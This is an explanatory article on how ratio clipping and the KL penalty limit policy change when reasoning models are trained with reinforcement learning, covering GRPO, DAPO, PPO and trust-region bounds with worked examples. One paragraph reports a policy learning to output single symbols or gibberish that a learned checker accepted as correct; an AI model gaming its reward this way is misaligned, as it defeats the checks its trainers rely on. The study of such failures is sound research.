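# Ratio clipping as the remaining limit on policy change when reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty

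## The two limits on policy change, and the one that was removed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. These adjustments can also damage the model, so the training objective long included two limits on change. Ratio clipping is meant to stop the model moving too far from the version that produced the latest batch of attempts. The KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the model that training started from. From early 2025 onward, many published recipes for reasoning models removed the KL penalty and kept clipping.

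### One round of training

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model is called a *policy* because it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights.

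Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, published a complete recipe for training such a policy on mathematics problems. Their 32-billion-parameter model went from near zero to 50 points on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students. One round of training in *DAPO*, a *rollout step*, goes like this:

1. The software stores a snapshot of the current policy. This snapshot is the *old policy*, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
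2. The old policy writes 16 responses to each of 512 problems, 8,192 responses in all.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.
4. Each response gets an *advantage*: its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average is −0.5, each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response inherits the response's advantage.
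5. The optimiser works through the responses in 16 batches of 512 and changes the weights after each batch. Each change is a *gradient update*. It pushes up the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest.

The updated policy then becomes the old policy for the next round. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a fixed rule can verify the answers.

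All 16 updates in a round use responses generated by the old policy. The current policy has already changed by the last update, so the responses no longer quite represent it, and the clip addresses this mismatch.

### Two terms, two comparisons

Most of these recipes start from an objective called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives every sampled token a score:

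$$J_{i,t}=\underbrace{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)}_{\text{clip: compares with the old policy}}-\underbrace{\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{penalty: compares with the reference policy}}$$

Here $i$ numbers the responses to a problem, $t$ numbers the tokens in a response, and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. Training maximises the average of these scores, taken first over the tokens of each response, then over the responses to each problem, and finally over the problems. The *probability ratio*

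$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

is the current policy's probability for a sampled token, given the problem $q$ and the response so far, divided by the old policy's probability for the same token.

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.30, in a response that turned out right. The updates push that token up until its probability passes 0.36. Beyond that point the expression inside the minimum is constant, and the token contributes no further gradient. (*DAPO* sets the upper end at 1.28, a change called clip-higher.)

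The KL term instead compares the policy being trained with the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a stored model that is usually the one training started from. The old policy is replaced at every rollout step, while the reference policy stays fixed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the term's weight. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the reasoning model that prompted much of the work since, uses 0.001. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the term.

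### What the penalty charges for

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a solution reaches a point where the next token can only be "so" or "wait". The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training has made the current policy more likely to reconsider, so it gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the current policy from the reference policy is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies changes the result to 0.37. The divergence grows without bound as the reference policy's probability for "wait" approaches zero.

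Total variation distance is a simpler measure of the same gap. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Here the distance is 0.4, because 0.4 has to move from "so" to "wait". The theory of safe update sizes uses this distance, though GRPO does not.

Training code does not normally sum over all the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone, as $x-\ln x-1$ with $x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. In the example, the estimate is 0.81 for "wait" and 0.21 for "so". The current policy draws each half the time, so the average estimate is 0.51, which equals the exact divergence.

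In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024; current version 2026) write the GRPO update as one coefficient per token: the ratio times the advantage, plus $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$. For "wait", the second term, which is the penalty, equals $-0.8\beta$, or −0.032 at $\beta=0.04$ and −0.0008 at $\beta=0.001$. Both values are small next to an advantage of 1.73, but the penalty pushes "wait" down every time it comes up, while advantages change sign from one response to the next and partly cancel. A small $\beta$ can therefore matter over thousands of updates, and its effect is hard to guess from its size.

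### Why DAPO dropped it

The penalty came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method for making chatbots helpful and polite. In RLHF, the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, so its text stays close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

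*DAPO* argues against the KL penalty in a few sentences. It says that RLHF aims to align the model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but a model that learns long chains of reasoning can end up far from where it began, "thus this restriction is not necessary". The paper gives no measurements to support this argument. Its results table breaks down the rise from 30 to 50 points by technique, but has no row for removing the penalty.

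There are also two different reasons for dropping the KL penalty: the policy has to move far from the reference model to learn to reason, and the penalty hinders this, or the policy moves far even with the penalty, which then isn't worth the compute. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, gives the second reason. It says that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless", and that the compute needed to run a reference model is unjustified. The two reasons can't both hold at the same value of $\beta$, because a penalty that doesn't affect how far the policy moves can't also be holding it back.

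*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of training steps, but DeepSeek kept the KL penalty and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The fact that reasoning models move far from their initial policy therefore does not settle whether to penalize that movement.

### Not needed

Two further arguments hold that training can do without the penalty, whatever its effect on scores.

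One reason to remove the KL penalty is to save memory. As Wang and colleagues note, classic RLHF keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. GRPO removes the value model by comparing responses within a group, a rule-based checker replaces the reward model, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference policy, leaving only the policy itself. The clip takes little memory by comparison, since it needs only the old policy's probabilities for the tokens it sampled. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, leaves the penalty out "for simplicity and memory saving" and gives no deeper reason.

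The other argument for removing the KL penalty, and the best one, concerns how answers are checked. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate. A rule that compares the final answer with the known one is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar text, so replacing the reward model with such a rule removes that reason for keeping the policy close to the reference model.

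*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) provides evidence for the premise by comparing checkers during training, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When a small language model fine-tuned as a checker supplied the training reward, that reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 iterations, mostly because the policy had learned to output single symbols or gibberish that the checker accepted. The rule-based checker showed no such gap. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the risk of this kind of exploitation as its reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks.

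The argument holds only when the checker is reliable, though. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate websites and phone apps. Several clicks may be right at a given step, but the training data record only one, so the checker marks the other valid actions as failures. The paper therefore keeps a moderate KL penalty, and reports that this makes scores on recorded data a better guide to success on live tasks.

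The argument also omits the KL penalty's other purpose, preserving what the starting model could already do. An exact checker for mathematics does not test whether the model has kept unrelated abilities, such as writing a letter.

### Harmful

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim that the penalty makes models worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with the penalty in the loss, once with it subtracted from the reward, and once without it. The run without the penalty had the highest average score over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and its responses grew longest. Both forms of the penalty slowed training and used computation that could have gone into raising the reward. If that is right, the penalty does restrain the policy, and Mistral's "regardless" is too strong as a general statement.

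Two mechanisms have been proposed for how a KL penalty could hinder the training of reasoning models. The first, from *DeepSeek-R1*, concerns response length. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clip, is usually run with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward at every token. A longer response therefore loses more reward, which may discourage the long responses that reasoning needs. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the second in its account of ProRL, a method for very long training runs. As the policy diverges from a fixed reference, the penalty grows until it dominates the objective, and learning stalls after a few hundred steps.

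In other experiments, the harm from the penalty appears small or dependent on the task. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and reached an average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with the penalty and 54.0 without it, up from 41.5 before training. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and found that its effect was not monotonic.

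*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty on models that handle both images and text. The model trained without the penalty did better on visual mathematics for most of training, but its score later fell while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper attributes the other model's weaker results to forgetting. Training without the penalty does not always have this effect. The 32-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained without it scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3 for the base model.

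Training sometimes collapses when the KL penalty is removed. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained models to answer questions about space and layout. Training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that GRPO collapses at $\beta=0$ when the reward is sparse and comes only at the end. But its penalty compares the policy with the snapshot that generated the data, so the result is evidence about the size of single steps and tells us little about how far the policy moves from the starting model.

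These experiments suggest that the KL penalty is least needed in mathematics with an exact checker, and is worth keeping where rewards are ambiguous or general abilities matter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) similarly reports, from a large production model, that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

### Who dropped it and who kept it

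Recipes from 2025 that train without a KL penalty include *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *DAPO*, *Magistral* and Dr. GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues add Skywork-OR1 and Lite PPO to the list. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, also omits the penalty and uses a rule-based checker. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a model to find faults in proofs, using DAPO's clip settings of 0.2 and 0.28 and no penalty. Its rewards come from another language model acting as judge, so the strongest argument for omitting the penalty, that the checker cannot be fooled, does not apply.

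*DeepSeek-R1*, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, ProRL, and *GUI-Libra* keep the KL penalty, with *DeepSeek-V3.2* setting its strength by domain. Yang and colleagues write that recent RLVR work often sets the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to zero, while Wang and colleagues write that most papers include the penalty. Both can be true, since a practice can be common without appearing in most papers.

*DeepSeek-R1* is close to a mirror image of *DAPO*. In its first stage of reinforcement learning it kept the penalty and set the clip's $\varepsilon$ to 10, which puts the upper limit at 11 and the lower limit below zero, where no ratio can go. (The report writes the ratio for a whole response, where small changes at each token multiply, so 11 is less generous than it sounds.)

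Ratio clipping compares the current policy with a recent snapshot of it, so it does not replace the KL penalty, which compares the current policy with the reference policy. *DAPO*, for example, replaces the snapshot after every 16 gradient updates. *DeepTool* (2026), another recipe for reasoning with tools, sets $\beta$ to 0 and describes the clip as a guard against "excessive deviation from the reference policy", but the clip does not measure that deviation. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the clip has no effect because the policy gets exactly one update per batch of responses. The current and old policies are therefore identical when the optimiser computes the gradient, and every ratio equals 1.

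## How the clip works inside one update

Ratio clipping is older than reasoning models. Its inventors wanted to update a policy several times on one batch of data without ruining the policy, which is a narrower aim than limiting change over a whole run.

### The original purpose

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move on the strength of data that its previous version generated. Such data show how well each action worked in the situations that the old policy got into. An estimate of the new policy's performance from these data is accurate while the two policies are nearly the same, and becomes less reliable as they separate. The paper proves a lower bound:

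$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the true performance, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the estimate from the old policy's data, $D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, and $C$ is a constant. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old policy's performance is certain to improve the policy. In practice the theoretical value of $C$ allows only tiny steps, so the paper's algorithm, TRPO, maximises the estimate while capping the average KL divergence from the old policy. The policies within the cap form the *trust region*.

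TRPO's cap requires complicated calculations. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with the clip, which takes a few lines of code. Their algorithm, PPO, passes over each batch several times, and they report that doing this without a limit often leads to "destructively large policy updates". They compared training with no limit, with clipping and with a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without a limit scored −0.39, clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74.

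That KL penalty compared the current policy with the old policy, as the clip does. Training also began from a random policy, so there was no starting model worth staying close to.

The same reason for clipping applies to language models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that large models and long responses require large batches to make full use of the hardware, and that developers then split each batch into mini-batches for several gradient updates. The clip excludes from the gradient the samples that least fit the current policy.

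### Six cases

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30, then under *DAPO*'s limits of 0.8 and 1.28, that probability can fall to 0.24 or rise to 0.384 before the ratio leaves the clip range. The objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio and, separately, by the clipped ratio, then keeps the smaller product. The table shows the results for the two advantages in the earlier example, +1.73 for a right response and −0.58 for a wrong one.

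| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller product | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.38 | unclipped | on, pushes up |
| +1.73 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | equal | on, pushes up |
| +1.73 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 2.42 | 2.21 | clipped | off |
| −0.58 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.41 | −0.46 | clipped | off |
| −0.58 | 0.33 | 1.1 | −0.64 | −0.64 | equal | on, pushes down |
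| −0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 | −0.81 | −0.74 | unclipped | on, pushes down |

The gradient measures how much the objective changes when the weights change slightly. When the clipped product is the smaller one, the token contributes nothing to the gradient. For example, raising the token's probability from 0.42 to 0.43 in a correct response leaves the product at 2.21. In the other four cases, the smaller product still depends on the token's current probability, so the token still contributes to the gradient.

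Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, derive the gradient case by case, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the clip as an explicit mask. In the notation used so far, one token's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{i,t}=M_{i,t}\; r_{i,t}\;\hat A_i\;\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

$$M_{i,t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_i>0 \text{ and } r_{i,t}>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_i<0 \text{ and } r_{i,t}<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

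The mask $M_{i,t}$ is zero only when the token's probability ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction the reward pushes it. A token whose ratio has moved in the opposite direction keeps its gradient, however far the ratio has moved, so the clip never blocks an update that would bring the ratio back toward 1.

The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms because using the clipped ratio alone would remove the gradient from every token outside the range, including a token in a correct response that had become less likely. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version on control tasks in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it performed extremely badly.

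The ratio also appears in the gradient as a weight. For a positive advantage, the weight of an active token lies between 0 and 1.28. For a negative advantage, it starts at 0.8 and has no upper limit. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) aims to add one. Suppose the probability of a token in a wrong response has risen from 0.03 to 0.30 since sampling. Its ratio is 10, so the gradient pushes the probability down ten times as strongly as it would have at the start. This push is back towards the old policy, but one that large may take the probability well below 0.03.

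### No pull back towards the old policy

Switching off a token's gradient does not undo movement that has already happened. Colletti and Holzinger make this precise by showing that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each token reproduces the clip's gradient exactly. The coefficient is zero in the four cases where the gradient is on. In the two cases where it is off, the coefficient is just large enough to reduce the token's effective advantage to zero.

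GRPO's KL penalty pushes a token that has become too likely back down even when the advantage is zero. With the clip alone, the token's probability falls back only if the rewards push it down or updates on other tokens happen to lower it.

Wang, He and colleagues proposed adding a force that pulls the ratio back once it passes the limit, which they call *rollback*. Past the limit, their objective slopes downward where PPO's is flat, so the token's gradient reverses. They report better scores and faster learning than PPO on control tasks. DAPO and GRPO use the flat version. Even if they used rollback, it would pull the policy towards the old policy, not the starting model.

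### How a ratio passes the limit

The mask depends on the ratio before a gradient update and doesn't limit the ratio afterwards. If the example token has reached a probability of 0.38, its ratio is about 1.27 and it still gets its full gradient. The next update could raise the probability to 0.45, a ratio of 1.5, and the mask would remove the token's gradient only after that update.

Updates on other tokens can also move a clipped token's ratio. All tokens share weights, so a change that makes "wait" more likely in one solution tends to make it more likely at similar points in others. Wang, He and colleagues prove that a ratio already outside the range moves further out, for a small enough step, whenever the gradient of the whole batch points partly in the direction that pushes that ratio outward. They found that this condition held in 25 to 45 per cent of a million samples from control tasks,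 depending on the task. Momentum adds to the effect because the optimiser keeps moving the weights partly in the direction of earlier gradients, including those of tokens that the mask has since switched off.

Shared weights matter even more in *DAPO* than in the original PPO. *DAPO*'s 16 mini-batches do not overlap, so each response is used in exactly one gradient update per rollout step, and a token's own gradient acts at most once. If the token's ratio is already above 1.28 at that update, updates on other responses must have moved it there. Afterward, the mask no longer affects the token, and the remaining updates can move its ratio any distance before the next snapshot. PPO passes over the same data several times, so the mask applies to each token repeatedly.

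Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, so token ratios can also shift when an update changes which sub-networks are used. Zheng and colleagues found that a single gradient update to a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind changed roughly 10 per cent of the sub-networks used for the same response. The ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO training did not converge properly without a workaround.

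On control tasks, measured ratios go far past the clipping limits. With an upper limit of 1.2, Wang, He and colleagues recorded ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from 0.007 to 4.48 for a simulated four-legged robot, with limits of 0.9 and 1.1. The extremes grew with the number of passes over each batch. These experiments used different kinds of policy and often many more passes than language-model training does, so their figures don't carry over directly.

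Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for dozens of updates on fixed responses to 1,000 prompts. Token probabilities and entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, both moved far from the old policy's. However, their methods reduced gradients gradually instead of switching them off at a limit, so the result shows that heavy reuse of a batch can move a policy far, but not how much of that movement a hard clip would prevent.

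### The first update, and batches with only one

At the first gradient update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect, as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. In *DAPO*, this applies to the first 512 of the 8,192 responses. The clip can act on the remaining 7,680, and it acts more often as the updates accumulate.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) concludes that, if the steps are small enough, the average clipped update leaves a policy unchanged only where the average unclipped update would also leave it unchanged. The clip can therefore alter the path training takes, but it does not create stopping points. In the paper's experiments with exact updates, the clip was active on 54 to 100 per cent of samples early in training, and every run still ended at a stopping point of unclipped training.

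Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers. They used one gradient update per batch, so the clip was never active. The reward rose, then collapsed, and the policy moved far from the reference policy. When they added a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$, the reward still collapsed, falling to zero at around step 900.

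Training with a single update per batch does not always collapse. Hu and colleagues got their best scores with one update per batch and no KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues, whose training did collapse, tested only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their result shows that fresh data alone do not guarantee stability, and that an inactive clip cannot help when training goes wrong.

The ratios start at 1, with one exception. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues measured the difference on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio between the two programs' probabilities was highly volatile for rare tokens. If the training code uses the sampling program's probabilities as the old policy's, the clip can stop a rare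 token from contributing to the gradient before the policy has changed.

The usual remedy is to recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training program, which puts the first ratios back at 1. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, this took roughly 15 per cent of the computation in each step.

### What sets the size of a step

Because the mask does not cap the size of a gradient update, the optimiser's settings have to. *DAPO* uses AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ that it reaches gradually over the first 20 rollout steps. Leaving aside some small corrections, AdamW changes each weight $\theta_j$ by

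$$\Delta\theta_j\approx\alpha\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m_j$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, and $v_j$ is a running average of the gradient's square. When successive gradients agree, the fraction is close to 1 or −1. When they mostly cancel, it is close to 0. A weight therefore typically moves by no more than about one millionth per update, or 16 millionths per rollout step. That is tiny for one weight, but *DAPO*'s model has 32 billion of them, and they all move together.

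Because AdamW divides by $\sqrt{v_j}$, the clip mainly affects which tokens determine the direction of an update, and has much less influence on its length. If the mask halved the gradient at every update without changing its direction, both $m_j$ and $\sqrt{v_j}$ would halve, and the step would stay the same size. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that the size of updates in Adam, on which AdamW is based, is largely insensitive to the scale of the gradient.

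Many training programs also scale the whole gradient down when its norm, or overall length across all the weights, exceeds a threshold. AdamW would likewise cancel out a constant reduction, so this limit helps mostly against sudden spikes.

The remaining setting is the number of updates per batch. Chen and colleagues describe usual practice as either one update or about four, and Zheng and colleagues use four. *DAPO* uses 16, which is high by comparison. With more updates at a given learning rate, the policy can change more before the next snapshot, and more tokens are clipped.

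Evidence from control tasks also suggests that these settings can matter more than the clip. Colletti and Holzinger cite Ilyas and colleagues, who found that PPO's auxiliary optimisations, rather than its clip, kept the policy within the trust region.

### How many tokens the clip stops

Published figures for the share of clipped tokens differ widely. In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) tracked this share through training on four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It rose on all four with *DAPO*'s method, but with GRPO it rose on the two smaller models and fell on the two larger ones.

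They also measured clipping in GSPO, Zheng and colleagues' method, which computes one averaged ratio for a whole response and clips all its tokens together. GSPO clipped an average of more than 11 per cent of tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model and more than 15 per cent on the 14-billion one, far more than the methods that clip token by token. Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO clipped about a hundredth as many tokens as GSPO. If the same gap held in the DCPO experiments, GRPO would clip roughly one token in a thousand, though that estimate combines results from two set-ups.

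The shares are this low because most tokens are nearly certain. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, about 95 per cent of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 training steps. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2. For *DAPO*'s limit of 1.28, the threshold is 0.78. These tokens can still hit the lower limit, but only if their probability falls a lot, such as from 0.95 to below 0.76.

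*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports much higher clip shares for *DAPO*'s method, at 35 to 50 per cent of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 and 5 to 15 per cent of those above 0.8. Those runs were off-policy, so they trained on responses from an earlier version of the policy. Older data spread the ratios more widely, which probably explains part of the difference. A clip share therefore means little without the number of updates per batch and the age of the data.

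Even when the share is low, the clip can be essential. Zhang and colleagues trained with two updates per batch and removed the two parts of the gradient formula one at a time. Removing the ratio as a weight made almost no difference, but removing the mask made training unstable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports the same pattern, with training collapsing when it ran without clipping. The exception was Dr. GRPO, which stayed stable for 300 steps when Zhang and colleagues trained it without the mask. They attribute this to its smaller updates, which again suggests that step size limits policy change more than the clip does.

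## What the clip bounds in a single step, and what it misses

If clipping kept every ratio inside the clip range, the policy could move only a limited distance in one rollout step, and that limit would be easy to calculate. In real training, however, ratios can leave the range, and the training code computes them only for the tokens that the old policy sampled.

### The ideal case at one position

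At any position in a response, a rollout step makes some tokens in the vocabulary more likely and others less likely. Let $a$ be the share of the old policy's probability that belonged to the tokens that rise. If no ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, those tokens together gain at most $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\,a$. The remaining tokens held $1-a$, and if no ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, they lose at most $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}(1-a)$. Probabilities sum to 1, so the gain equals the loss, and both equal the total variation distance:

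$$D_{\text{TV}}\ \le\ \min\big(\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\,a,\ \varepsilon_{\text{low}}(1-a)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{low}}+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}$$

The minimum is largest when its two terms are equal, which gives the expression on the right. With both limits at 0.2, the distance is at most 0.10. A policy reaches that maximum if the probabilities of "so" and "wait" go from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. *DAPO*'s limits of 0.2 and 0.28 raise the maximum to 0.117, so in the ideal case clip-higher increases it by only about a sixth.

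*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a corresponding KL divergence of about $\varepsilon^2/2$ at each position, or 0.02 nats at $\varepsilon=0.2$. The exact value for the move from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.0204 nats.

### The ideal case over a whole response

These amounts are small, but a reasoning model's response can run to 10,000 tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give a bound for the response as a whole. They wanted to explain why RLVR leaves many of a model's stored weights unchanged, and part of their explanation is that each step stays close to the policy it started from, even without a KL penalty. For a policy trained with clipping alone, their lemma says

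$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[T]\cdot\max\{-\ln(1-\varepsilon),\ \ln(1+\varepsilon)\}$$

where $T$ is the length of a response. The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the average sum of the tokens' log ratios. If every ratio stays in range, no term in that sum can exceed the larger log limit, which is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223, at $\varepsilon=0.2$. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore allows about 2,230 nats. At that divergence, a typical response from the new policy would be about $e^{2{,}230}$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

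For small steps, the lemma's bound tightens to order $\varepsilon^2$. The looser bound assumes the worst possible value for every log ratio, but some tokens' probabilities must fall for others to rise, so positive and negative log ratios largely cancel. At $\varepsilon^2/2$ per position, 10,000 tokens give about 200 nats, which is less than a tenth of the looser figure but still enough to make the two policies' responses easy to tell apart.

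Neither figure is a forecast. Most tokens in a response are nearly certain and hardly move, so the actual divergence is normally far lower. The figures do show that the clip range cannot supply the guarantee that motivated trust regions in the first place. Qi and colleagues rework the guarantee from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* for language models, where the reward arrives once, at the end of a response. One of their two bounds is

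$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ L-4\,\xi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\text{TV},t}\Big]$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average reward, $L$ is the improvement estimated from the old policy's data, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and the sum is over the total variation distances at all positions. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a distance of 0.10 at each of 10,000 positions, the subtracted term is 4,000, although the average reward cannot change by more than 2. To bring that term below 1, the distance would have to average less than 0.000025 per position. Even a clip that worked perfectly would therefore be a rule of thumb that has to be justified by experiments.

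### Ratios outside the range

Clipping only switches off a token's gradient once the ratio has passed a limit, so it does not enforce the range, although Zhu and colleagues' lemma assumes that it does.

*EPIC* shows how much this matters with a two-token example. Suppose the old policy gives "so" and "wait" a probability of 0.5 each, and "so" has a positive advantage while "wait" has a negative one. When the probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, both tokens are at their limits and the clipped objective becomes flat. If the probabilities move further apart, the objective stays constant, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one grows without bound. It is 1.6 nats at 0.99 and 0.01, and 3.9 nats at 0.9999 and 0.0001. These two tokens' own gradients would not move the policy that far, but updates on other tokens might, without lowering the objective.

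Before reasoning models existed, Wang, He and colleagues showed in work on control tasks that PPO neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. Trust Region-Guided PPO, a 2019 method, set the clip limits from a KL divergence instead of fixing them in advance. Several proposals from 2026 return to that idea, for a reason that is much more pressing in language models.

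### Only the sampled token counts

A robot in a simple control task may choose among a handful of actions. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the clip checks only the one that the old policy sampled. The total variation distance at a position depends on all of them:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\,|r-1|\,\big]$$

The average is over tokens drawn from the old policy. Qi and colleagues point out that the clip in effect estimates this average from a single draw. The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong in any given case.

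Suppose one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and another's rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The distance between the old and new policies is 0.19, nearly twice the maximum in the ideal case. The old policy samples the likely token 99 times out of 100. That token's ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clip range, and it gives a single-draw estimate of the distance of 0.096. The rare token's ratio is 20, which gives an estimate of 9.5, far above the largest possible distance. Weighted by how often they occur, the two estimates average 0.19, but training code normally computes only one of them. If the likely token occurs in a wrong response, the clip doesn't remove its gradient, so the updates keep lowering its probability.

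If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a correct response, its ratio is 100, so the clip sets its gradient to zero even though the probability rose by less than 0.01. The clip therefore stops this change but permits one about 19 times as large.

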